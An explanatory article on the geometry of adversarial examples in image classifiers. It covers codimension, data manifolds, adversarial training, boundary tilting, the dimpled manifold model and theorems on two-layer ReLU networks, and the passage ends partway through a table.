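# The geometry of adversarial examples: codimension, data manifolds and the data needs of adversarial training

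## What are adversarial examples, data manifolds and codimension?

An adversarial example is an input that lies very close to a real one but that a machine-learning classifier labels wrongly. In the usual illustration, an attacker changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that recognised the original labels the altered version an ostrich. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found such images for every network and every sample they tried. The problem is still open. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a standard image network that labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% when an attacker can perturb them.

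Researchers disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute them to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. A geometric explanation is that images seem to occupy a thin, low-dimensional set within the much larger space of possible pixel values, and that training makes a classifier correct on that set but leaves it unconstrained in the many directions that lead off it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, developed this idea into definitions and theorems. Their central quantity is the codimension, which is the number of those directions.

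### Classifiers, distances and attacks

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The length of this list is the input dimension, d, and each image is a point in d-dimensional space. A classifier f assigns one of C labels to every point in that space, including the vast majority that look like static on a screen. This divides the space into regions, one for each label, and the surfaces where regions meet form the decision boundary.

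How close two images are depends on the choice of distance. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the d numbers. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. Under the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, an attacker can shift every number by up to eight steps on a 255-step colour scale but cannot strongly change even one pixel. If all 3,072 numbers shift by the full amount, the ℓ2 length of the change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The ℓ2 distance can thus be up to √d times the ℓ∞ distance, so budgets in the two distances are not directly comparable.

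An adversarial example for a correctly labelled input x is a point x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x), where ε is the budget. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the shortest ℓ2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping the pixel values valid, without fixing ε in advance. On AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1. Researchers now usually fix ε and measure robust accuracy, the share of test images for which no point in the ball around the image fools the network. They cannot check every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, so they run a set of strong attacks. The measured figure is an upper bound because, as Salvatore and colleagues note, a better attack may exist.

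### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard defence is to train on the attacks themselves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one optimisation problem with two layers:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y is the correct label of x, L is the loss (which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label) and E is the average over the data.

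The inner step attacks the network: it holds the network fixed and searches the ball around x for the input with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which shifts every number in the image slightly in whichever direction raises the loss, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on a version that needs less computation, a single step of full size ε. The outer step holds the perturbed images fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss on them. Training alternates between the two steps.

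If the loss is near zero for every allowed perturbation, no attack within the budget can succeed. But the formula averages over the whole data distribution, and a real training run has only a finite sample from it. Training therefore searches only the balls around the training points, and the geometric criticism of adversarial training is based on this difference.

### Manifolds, and a circle in 500 dimensions

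A manifold is a set that looks flat when viewed closely enough. Near any point of a k-dimensional manifold, k coordinates are enough to specify a position. A curve has k = 1 and a surface has k = 2.

A circle of radius 1 in the plane has one tangent direction at each point, along the circle, and one normal direction, perpendicular to it. The codimension of a manifold is d − k, where d is the dimension of the surrounding space and k is the dimension of the manifold, so the circle has codimension 2 − 1 = 1.

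The same circle can be placed in 500-dimensional space by adding 498 zeros to the coordinates of each of its points. It still has one tangent direction at every point, but it now has 499 normal directions: the old one along the radius and one for each added coordinate. Its codimension is therefore 499. Any small perturbation splits in exactly one way into a tangent part and a normal part. If the perturbation's direction is random, the tangent part makes up on average only 1/500 of its squared length, so nearly all of the movement is off the circle.

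### The manifold hypothesis

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, attribute such structure mostly to physical constraints. Pictures of one object under changing light and camera position, for example, vary in only a few ways, however many pixels they have. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, study the dSprites images, where the manifold is known exactly. Each image shows a square, an ellipse or a heart on a 64 by 64 grid, and each shape varies only in size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. Each class is therefore a 4-dimensional manifold in 4,096 dimensions, with codimension 4,092. For photographs, the manifold's dimension k is unknown, though one estimate for the natural images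 of a CIFAR-10 class is about 20.

Without limits on how complicated the manifold can be, no finite dataset could count against the manifold hypothesis. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that any finite set of points with distances between them fits onto some smooth two-dimensional surface, with those distances almost unchanged, if the surface can be as complicated as necessary. The hypothesis gains content from limits on the manifold's volume, how sharply it bends and how close it comes to touching itself. Fefferman and colleagues include such limits in their formal test. The limits also matter for robustness, because a surface that winds past every data point has a huge area and takes a great many samples to cover.

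For classification, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume one manifold per class, M₁ to M_C, and call their union the data manifold M. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) give some evidence that the classes are separate in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*. They observe that one can morph any handwritten 2 into any other 2 through a series of 2s, while a path from a 2 to an 8 probably passes through images that are neither. They tested this with a type of image generator that can only produce a connected set. If the classes are disconnected, a separate generator for each class should beat a single generator with the same computing budget. On CIFAR-10, the separate generators had an image-quality score of 133.3 and the single generator 146.7 (lower is better), while splitting the data at random instead of by class gave 154.7. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes,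 the single generator scored much better, and Brown and colleagues suspect that each class had too few images. They also found that estimated dimension differs between classes, so using a single k for all of them is a simplification.

### The ε-tube and the half-gap

Suppose an attacker may start from any point of M and move it by up to ε. The points within reach form the ε-tube:

M^ε = { x : the distance from x to M is at most ε }

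For the circle in the plane, the tube is a flat ring of width 2ε. In three dimensions it is a solid ring, like a doughnut, and in 500 dimensions its cross-section is a 499-dimensional ball. In general, the tube contains a (d − k)-dimensional ball of radius ε centred at each point of the manifold and perpendicular to it. The tube M^ε therefore has the full dimension d and a positive d-dimensional volume, although M has only dimension k and no d-dimensional volume.

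A classifier is robust at budget ε if it gives the label i to every point of the tube around Mᵢ, for every class i. This is stricter than high robust accuracy, which concerns only the images in a test set and allows some errors.

A classifier can meet this demand only if the classes are far enough apart. The half-gap, r, is half the smallest distance between two class manifolds. If ε is r or more, the point midway between the two closest classes belongs to both tubes, and no classifier can give it both labels. If ε is less than r, the tubes are disjoint and a robust classifier always exists. A point in the tube of Mᵢ is at most ε from Mᵢ and at least 2r − ε from every other class, which is more than ε, so labelling each point by its nearest class manifold is correct on the whole tube. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved a version of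 this for any data whose classes lie at least 2r apart. However, the nearest-manifold rule requires the complete manifolds, and a learner has only points sampled from them.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call r the reach of the decision axis, which is the set of points equally near to two class manifolds and nearer to no other. This can be confusing because geometers use "reach" for the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the set, and that also depends on how a single manifold bends. A circle of radius 0.1 whose nearest neighbour from another class lies 2 away has a half-gap of 1, but the reach of the data in the geometers' sense is only 0.1.

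A training set X is a δ-cover of M if every point of M is within distance δ of a training point, so a smaller δ means a denser sample. The Voronoi cell of a training point is the region of inputs at least as close to it as to any other training point. The cells fill the whole space and overlap only at their boundaries. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training point, so it gives one label to each cell.

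### Two parallel sheets

A simple example that can be calculated by hand shows most of the effects. It has two flat k-dimensional sheets in d-dimensional space, one for each class. In the first sheet, the coordinates x₁ to x_k range over a fixed interval and all the others are 0. The second sheet is a copy, shifted so that its last coordinate, x_d, equals 2. The distance between the sheets is 2, so r = 1, and a robust classifier can exist for any ε below 1.

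At a point in the interior of the first sheet, k directions run along the sheet and d − k are perpendicular, or normal, to it. Only one normal direction, x_d, points towards the other class. Moving a distance s in any of the other d − k − 1 leaves the point at distance s from its own sheet and √(4 + s²) from the other, so it stays nearer to its own class however far it goes. With k = 2 and codimension 500, this is true of 499 of the 500 normal directions. A classifier must still label points correctly along those 499 directions.

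Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, used these sheets for experiments with k = 2 and sides running from −10 to 10. They put the training points on a square grid with spacing √2 and the test points at the centres of the squares. Each centre is 1 from the nearest training points, so the grid is a δ-cover with δ = 1. Away from the edges of the sheet, the Voronoi cell of a training point is a square of side √2 within the sheet. The cell extends without limit in the normal directions, except towards the other sheet, where it stops halfway, at x_d = 1.

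### What the model assumes

The model requires that the classes do not touch, since otherwise r = 0 and there is no positive ε to defend against. Yang and colleagues checked this on real images. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest pair from different classes is 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, which would make r about 0.106, more than three times the usual ε of 0.031. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the closest pair is 0.094 apart, but only after they removed three of 73,257 images as noise or duplicates with conflicting labels. These distances are upper bounds on the true gap, because the underlying manifolds may be closer together than the samples, but they make the assumption reasonable for benchmark images.

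Every point must also have one certain label. This excludes problems in which even the best possible classifier would be unsure, such as classifying a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The label also applies throughout the tube, so any point within ε of the cat manifold is by definition a cat. This is hard to dispute when the perturbation is invisible, but it becomes doubtful for a large ε, when the perturbation may change what the picture shows.

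The strongest assumption is that the attacker can start from any point on the manifold, including images that no one has taken yet. A defender with a finite training set must therefore classify correctly around points that are not in the set. This is why Khoury and Hadfield-Menell treat robustness as a problem of generalisation, and why the quantity to bound is the density of the sample, δ.

### Where the framework came from

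Computational geometers were studying sampling density before adversarial examples were known. They needed it for reconstruction, which means recovering a curve or surface from points sampled on it, such as those from a scanner. O'Rourke's *Computational Geometry Column 38* compares reconstructing a curve to a game of connect-the-dots and describes a 1998 advance by Amenta, Bern and Eppstein. They related the required density to the distance from the curve to its medial axis, the set of points with more than one nearest point on the curve. The medial axis is close where the curve turns sharply or two stretches of it run close together, so the sample must be dense there, while a few points suffice elsewhere. If the sample is dense enough, the reconstruction is provably correct.

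Shewchuk (2026), in *Better Sampling Bounds for Restricted Delaunay Triangulations*, proved that a standard method recovers the topology of a smooth surface if every point on the surface has a sample within 0.3245 times that point's distance to the medial axis. The previous bound was 0.18, which requires 3.25 times as many samples.

Khoury had worked on surface reconstruction with Shewchuk before turning to adversarial examples. He and Hadfield-Menell reused the tubes and Voronoi cells, and adapted the medial axis to include only points where two or more classes tie for nearest. They left out the triangulations that the older algorithms rely on, which can grow to the order of n^(d/2) pieces for n points in d dimensions and are impractical for images. A classifier only needs to assign the correct label near the manifold, which doesn't require reconstructing its shape.

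## Why can a classifier be right on all the data and wrong just beside it?

A two-class classifier usually computes a score g(x) from the input x and gives one label if the score is positive and the other if negative. The decision boundary is the set where g(x) = 0. Training adjusts g until it has the right sign at the training points, and testing checks the sign at other points from the same manifold. Neither step involves the value of g anywhere else.

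The two parallel sheets show how much freedom this leaves. Suppose that g labels every point of both sheets correctly and that the codimension is at least 2. The coordinate xₖ₊₁ is then 0 on both sheets, so the score

g′(x) = g(x) + c·xₖ₊₁

equals g at every training point and every test point, whatever the number c. The two classifiers have the same training loss and the same test accuracy. But each unit of movement along xₖ₊₁ now changes the score by an extra c, and a large enough c brings the boundary as close to the data as one likes. On a curved manifold, any function that is zero on M can take the place of c·xₖ₊₁. The values of the score on M settle its slope along M and leave its slope in the perpendicular directions open.

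Accuracy depends only on the sign of the score g(x), but robustness also depends on how fast the score changes as x moves. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the decision boundary is at least |g(x)|/L away from x.

### A linear example

Put one class at +1 and the other at −1 on the first axis, and add m coordinates that are 0 for both. Each class manifold is a single point, so k = 0 and the half-gap r is 1. The classifier is linear, with a weight of 1 on the first coordinate and a weight of size 0.1, of either sign, on each unused coordinate:

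g(x) = x₁ ± 0.1x₂ ± … ± 0.1xₘ₊₁

The score is exactly +1 for one class and −1 for the other, so accuracy is perfect for every m. The ℓ2 distance from a point to the boundary of a linear classifier is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector:

distance = 1/√(1² + m × 0.1²) = 1/√(1 + 0.01m)

| Unused coordinates (m) | Accuracy | ℓ2 distance to boundary | ℓ∞ distance to boundary | Tilt of boundary |
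|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0° |
| 100 | 100% | 0.71 | 0.091 | 45° |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.001 | 84° |

A robust classifier exists for any ε below 1, but with 10,000 unused coordinates this one fails at an ε of about 0.1. The shortest attack on the point at +1 lowers x₁ by 0.0099 and shifts each unused coordinate by 0.00099, against the sign of its weight. Together, the shifts in the unused coordinates account for about 99% of the fall in the score. Random noise would not reveal the problem, because the effects of its small changes mostly cancel out. A random perturbation typically needs a length of about 10 to reach the boundary, a hundred times that of the shortest attack.

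The example relies on the unused weights staying large, as well as on there being many of them. If each unused weight had size 1/√m instead of 0.1, the distance would be 0.71 for every m. Unused weights can stay large in a network because gradient descent never updates a weight whose input is always 0.

In the example, an attacker who may change only q of the unused coordinates, each by up to ε, can shift the score by 0.1qε, so halving q doubles the ε needed for the same shift. Deep networks are not linear, but they can behave almost linearly close to a given input. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes attacks that could change only randomly chosen coordinates of the input to ResNet50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photographs. Their success rate followed a formula that a simple linear model also gives. In *Adversarial Examples in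 Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved that small input changes cause large output changes in untrained networks with random weights, for any fixed depth and a wide range of widths. For trained networks, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) relate the strength of attacks to the gap between the input dimension and the dimension of the data.

### Boundary tilting

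The last column of the table gives the angle by which the unused weights tilt the boundary away from its best position, which is midway between the classes and perpendicular to the line joining them. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is the cosine of this angle. Tanay and Griffin (2016) based a general account of adversarial examples on such tilts in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They measure how strong a linear classifier's adversarial examples are by the angle between that classifier and the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose average is closer.

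Their main result is about tilting a boundary towards a direction in which the data have no variance. The tilt multiplies every data point's distance from the boundary by the same positive factor, so no label changes at any angle short of 90°. If the data have a little variance in that direction, few labels change. For example, if normally distributed data have a million times less variance in that direction than across it, turning the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels but shrinks typical distances to the boundary about sixfold.

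Tanay and Griffin argued against the view that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. They enlarged MNIST images of handwritten digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. The perturbation that fooled it on 99% of test digits grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to image width, and looked no fainter. This is compatible with the linear example. The coordinates added there carry no information about the class, but the pixels added by enlarging a digit do, so the distance between the classes grows too.

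Their other experiments show what tilted the boundary in practice. They used a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to make the gap between the classes as wide as possible, and varied its regularisation, the penalty that keeps the weights small. On the 3s and 7s, the tilt was about 4° with the strongest penalty and 83° with the weakest. With weak penalties, training error approached zero while test error rose, so the most tilted boundaries came from overfitting. The weights had grown in directions where the images vary little, but never in the roughly 145 of 784 directions where they do not vary at all. A support vector machine's weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, so a pixel that is black in every image gets a weight of zero. These experiments therefore support the geometry of the linear example, but not its source of tilt, which was leftover weights in directions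 where the images do not vary.

One of Tanay and Griffin's classifiers came close to that case. Before training it, they rescaled the digits so that they varied equally in every direction. Rounding errors had left a tiny variance in directions that should have had none, and the rescaling magnified it until those directions dominated the weights. The classifier still labelled 98.5% of test digits correctly, although a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could change the label.

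Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks overfit in the same way, but with curved boundaries. They did not test this. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gives an example consistent with it. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little random noise on each pixel and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ attacks of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it reached 99.9% training accuracy, and a perturbation of 0.01 then flipped almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but lost that robustness later as it bent its boundary to fit the wrong labels. The pixel noise makes these images vary in all 3,072 directions, so the codimension is 0, and adversarial examples evidently do not require high codimension.

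*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions, which would explain why attacks on adversarially trained networks stay closer to the image manifold.

### Two circles and a growing codimension

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested how codimension affects networks, using data whose manifold they knew exactly. The two classes were concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, so r = 1. They drew 1,000 random training points and 1,000 test points from each circle, and raised the codimension by adding coordinates that were always 0. The average spacing between samples was about 0.006 along the inner circle and 0.019 along the outer one, so gaps in the data cannot explain a failure at ε close to 1.

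Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained the network, which had one hidden layer of 100 units, without adversarial examples. They attacked it with a single step along the gradient and with a series of 30 smaller steps, and averaged the results over 20 retrainings. Robustness to both attacks fell steadily as the codimension rose. The same thing happened, with less variation between runs, when they trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

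Appending zeros to the data doesn't make the task harder. A network that ignored the new coordinates would be exactly as robust in 500 dimensions as in two, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider their network more than large enough to represent a nearly perfect robust boundary. A nearest-neighbour classifier with the same training points labelled almost all of the network's adversarial examples correctly. The decline in robustness must therefore come from what the trained network does in the added directions, as in the linear example.

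Circles are a very simple dataset, but Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found the same contrast in a harder task. Their program drew random curves as 60 by 60 images, and the network had to decide whether each curve crossed itself. Because the program could produce unlimited images with labels known to be correct, they trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million of them without repeating one. It labelled 98.75% of test images correctly. Pixel changes within an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, which are very hard to see, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%.

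Kindermans and Staats then attacked the network by changing the drawing program's settings, so that every altered image was still a genuine drawing of a curve, and recomputed the correct label each time. They tried nine attack sizes, and even the most effective left accuracy at 94.8%. They also trained networks on images with random pixel noise, which gives the data some variance in every direction, and this removed most of the effect of the pixel attack. Even 66 million examples had left the network unconstrained just off the manifold, and adding a little noise there did much to correct this.

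### Which way do the perturbations point?

If off-manifold directions cause adversarial examples, adversarial perturbations should point off the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on the circles by measuring the angle between each single-step perturbation and the normal space, the set of all directions perpendicular to the circle at that point. At every codimension, most perturbations were within 10° of the normal space.

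This needs a baseline, because even a random direction is nearly perpendicular to a circle in 500 dimensions. A direction lies within 10° of the normal space if its component along the circle is at most sin 10°, or 0.174 of its length. In the plane, 11% of random directions (40° out of 360°) meet this condition. In d dimensions, the component t along the circle has a density proportional to (1 − t²)^((d − 3)/2) and a typical size of 1/√d. Integrating this density gives the last column below.

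| Codimension | Input dimension (d) | Perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 11 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 101 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 501 | 93% | 99.99% |

At codimensions 1 and 10 the alignment is far stronger than chance. At 100 it is barely above chance, and at 500 it is below chance, with 7% of the perturbations falling outside the 10° limit compared with about one random direction in 10,000. This is probably because the network has learned large weights on the two coordinates that contain the circles, so its gradient has a larger component in that plane than a random direction has. Wherever the learned boundary is not perfectly round, part of the gradient runs along the circle.

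Even the strong angle results at low codimension support the mechanism less than they seem to. The normal space includes the radial direction, which leads straight to the other circle. At codimension 1 this is the only normal direction, so the 88% shows that attacks move points toward the other class, as they would against any sensible classifier. Showing that the added coordinates play a role would require separating the radial part of each perturbation from the rest, but the published angles combine them. The fall in robustness as codimension rises is much better evidence for the mechanism than the angle test.

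### The dimpled manifold model

Neither the circles nor boundary tilting explains how ordinary training brings the boundary so close to the data. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed an answer in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They picture the images as a flat horizontal sheet inside a cube, with clusters of two classes arranged like a chessboard. When they trained a network to separate the classes, the boundary was a second, nearly horizontal sheet close to the first, dipping just below the clusters of one class and rising just above those of the other. It did not form the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect.

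According to the model, training has two phases. In the first, which Shamir and colleagues call clinging, the boundary starts in a random position and training pushes it towards the misclassified examples above or below it, which soon brings it close to the whole image sheet. In the slower second phase, dimpling, the boundary bends just far enough to pass each example on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough if the score is steep in the vertical direction. A short vertical step from an image through its dimple produces an adversarial example. The step looks like noise because it is roughly perpendicular to the direction in which real images of the other class lie. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper.

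Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks with two or three input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to a ResNet50's decision boundary. This distance fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. The result is weaker evidence for clinging because, as they note, the distance was already small before training began.

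They also tested whether attacks on real image networks are perpendicular to the image manifold. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and reconstructs it. They divided the length of each ℓ2 perturbation by the length of its part along the manifold, so a higher ratio means a more perpendicular perturbation. For random directions, the ratio is about √(d/k). In a separate test, they confined the attack to the manifold and measured how much longer the perturbation had to be.

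| Images | d | k of autoencoder | Ratio for random directions | Ratio for attacks | Length of on-manifold attack, relative to an unrestricted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (planes and cars) | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet (goldfish and white sharks) | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The attacks were more perpendicular to the manifold than random directions only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. On MNIST they were much less perpendicular than random directions. Attacks confined to the manifold had to be about four to six times as long (last column), which is close to what a linear classifier would produce. For a linear classifier, confining an attack to a set of directions lengthens it by exactly the ratio in the previous column. The networks therefore behaved much as the linear example would predict, with many weak off-manifold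 directions adding up. These results are compatible with dimples but can be explained without them.

Soon after the model appeared, Yannic Kilcher, who reviews machine-learning papers on YouTube, rejected it in a June 2021 video and proposed a "Stretchy Feature Model" instead. A harder problem, which Shamir and colleagues list as open, is that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. If the slopes off the manifold came only from random starting weights, two networks with different starting weights would have unrelated slopes, and attacks would not transfer.

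Nakkiran measured how often attacks transfer between networks. On CIFAR-10, targeted attacks on one ResNet18 made a newly trained ResNet18 give the same wrong label 52.1% of the time under an ℓ∞ budget and 82.5% under an ℓ2 budget. He then built attacks that had to fool the first network without fooling ten others. These fooled the first network at least 98.6% of the time, but transferred to new networks only 0.8% of the time under the ℓ∞ budget and 1.7% under the ℓ2 budget. Leftover slopes would produce such non-transferring attacks, which are easy to find. The standard attacks must also exploit something the networks learned from their shared data.

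Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image so that a network mistook it for another class, gave it that wrong label, and trained a new network on the results. The new network labelled a surprising share of ordinary test images correctly, and they concluded that the perturbations contain real features of the target class which people cannot see. Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation instead. In their account, the attack moves each image across the first network's decision boundary. The second network's boundary stays close to these shifted images and bends back to fit their wrong labels, so it ends up almost where the first one was.

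That explanation does not easily account for Nakkiran's results. When he repeated the experiment with standard attacks, the new networks scored 23.7% (ℓ∞) and 33.2% (ℓ2) on ordinary test images, where guessing would give 10%. With his non-transferring attacks, they scored 2.5% and 2.8%. Both kinds of attack move images across the first network's boundary, so the difference can't be explained with only one "up" and one "down". Thousands of perpendicular directions could explain it, if the data influence the slope in some of them and leave it arbitrary in others. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues accept that overfitting and high dimensionality can also produce adversarial examples, and deny having claimed that the dataset alone is responsible.

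## What does training leave in directions where the data do not vary?

Theorems about two-layer networks show how the training data can shape some of the slopes leading off the manifold and leave others arbitrary. The arbitrary slopes are left over from the network's random initial weights.

### Weights that never move

A two-layer network with m hidden neurons computes the score

N(x) = u₁σ(w₁·x) + … + uₘσ(wₘ·x)

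Here wᵢ is the vector of neuron i's d first-layer weights, uᵢ is its output weight, and σ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Neuron i is active at x if wᵢ·x is positive. The correct label y is +1 or −1, and the loss L is a decreasing function of yN(x).

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to it. For the weight that connects input coordinate j to an active neuron i, the derivative is

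L′(yN(x)) · y · uᵢ · xⱼ

and for an inactive neuron it is 0. If coordinate j is 0 in every training input, the derivative is 0 at every step. The weight therefore ends training with exactly the random value it started with. The factor xⱼ also appears in deeper networks, as long as the first layer is fully connected. A network trained on the two circles in 500 dimensions thus keeps its starting weights on all 498 added coordinates, unless something other than the data shrinks them.

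The same holds if the data lie on a tilted subspace instead of one with zero coordinates. Each update to wᵢ is a multiple of a training input, so all the updates together stay within the subspace and the perpendicular part of wᵢ never changes. (This is true of plain gradient descent. The Adam optimiser rescales each coordinate separately, so its updates can leave a tilted subspace.)

### Data on an exact subspace

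Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, showed how these frozen weights affect robustness. They assume that the data lie on a k-dimensional linear subspace, and they train only the first layer, keeping the output weights fixed at ±1/√m. The first-layer weights start as independent normal variables with variance 1/d, a standard choice that keeps the size of each neuron's input steady as d grows.

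Here k is the dimension of the subspace, which can be larger than the dimension of the manifold inside it. For example, a circle is one-dimensional but spans a plane. A curved manifold may span the whole input space, and then the theorems do not apply.

Their first result concerns the gradient of the score at a point x₀ of the subspace. Its perpendicular part is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the active neurons, where ŵᵢ is the frozen, perpendicular part of wᵢ. Since x₀ has no perpendicular component, the frozen weights have no influence on which neurons are active. The sum is therefore an ordinary sum of independent random vectors. If a neurons are active, it has variance a/(md) in each of d − k directions, so its squared length is about a(d − k)/(md). With probability at least 1 − e^(−(d−k)/16), the true value is at least half of that:

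length of the off-manifold gradient ≥ √( a(d − k) / (2md) )

The upper bound is twice the lower bound. For data on a plane in 500 dimensions, with half of the neurons active, the length is almost certainly between 0.5 and 1. Both bounds depend on the fraction (d − k)/d, which cannot exceed 1. Raising that fraction from 0.9 to 0.99 increases them by only 5%, so the effect of adding unused dimensions levels off in ℓ2 distance.

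A steep gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because neurons can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues handle this by choosing a different direction from the gradient. To lower the score, they add up the frozen parts of all neurons with negative output weights and subtract those of all neurons with positive ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so each neuron responds mainly to its own term in the sum. A step in this direction raises the input to every negative neuron and never raises the input to a positive one. A long enough step makes the score negative, and a step in the opposite direction does the same for points with a negative score. The direction is the same for every point of the subspace, and only the length depends on x₀:

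‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · N(x₀) · (m/a₋) · √( d/(d − k) )

Here a₋ is the number of active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to the score, and N(x₀) is the size of the score. For points near the boundary, Melamed and colleagues estimate the score at no more than about (log d)², because the loss is so flat at that score that training has practically stopped. An input whose coordinates are each around 1 in size has length about √d, so the perturbation becomes small relative to the input as d grows.

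The proof requires the frozen parts to be nearly perpendicular, which limits the width of the network through the condition d − k ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d). This allows at most eight hidden neurons for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, and about 200 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Melamed and colleagues regard this restriction as a limitation of their technique. The gradient bound holds for any width.

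### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If the harm comes from the initial weights, smaller ones should reduce it, because the off-manifold gradient is proportional to the weights' standard deviation. Melamed and colleagues show that lowering this standard deviation from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) limits the gradient to 1/√d, so an adversarial perturbation must be about as long as the input. For CIFAR-10, this means dividing the usual initial weights by 78.

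The other remedy is weight decay, which adds a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² to the loss. T steps of size η then multiply every unused weight by (1 − ηλ)^T. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, values common in image training, the unused weights halve about every 14,000 steps. Shrinking them by a factor of 78 would take about 87,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. They divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors, trained the network, and attacked 200 images. Smaller starting weights made the network more robust to unrestricted attacks and to attacks perpendicular to the subspace, but made almost no difference to its robustness to attacks within the subspace. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the change affected robustness almost only in the directions that the theory identifies.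 Weight decay similarly moved the boundary away from the data in toy examples with 7 or 25 data points, and also in a five-layer network.

Small starting weights also help convolutional networks ignore irrelevant directions. In *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied images made of a few basic patterns surrounded by patches of random noise. They measured how many directions the learned filters occupy with the stable rank, which counts weak directions only in proportion to their strength. They proved that, if the starting weights are very small, the filters' stable rank approaches that of the clean patterns, even when the noise greatly raises the stable rank of the data. They did not measure robustness, so it remains open whether such filters are harder to attack.

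### Clusters with small offsets

Real images do not lie on an exact subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, leaving 5% spread over the other 2,856. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) analyses a model in which the data extend slightly into the extra dimensions. The data form J clusters, each with its own label. Within a cluster, points vary only in k shared directions, apart from a little noise. Each cluster also has a fixed random offset, with variance τ² in each of the d coordinates.

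The offset does not vary within a cluster, but it differs between clusters. It therefore helps to predict the label, and a network that trains for long enough will put weight on it. Unlike the frozen weights, these weights are learned. Haldar and colleagues call them "volatile biases" because on real data they add a constant to a neuron's input, while an attacker can change their contribution at will.

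Haldar and colleagues prove that a network trained to convergence almost always labels new points from the clusters correctly, but that perturbations of the sizes in the table below are enough to make it mislabel them. The table assumes that the two classes have equal numbers of clusters and omits constant factors.

| Perturbation | Sufficient size | If τ² = k/d and d is much larger than k |
|---|---|---|
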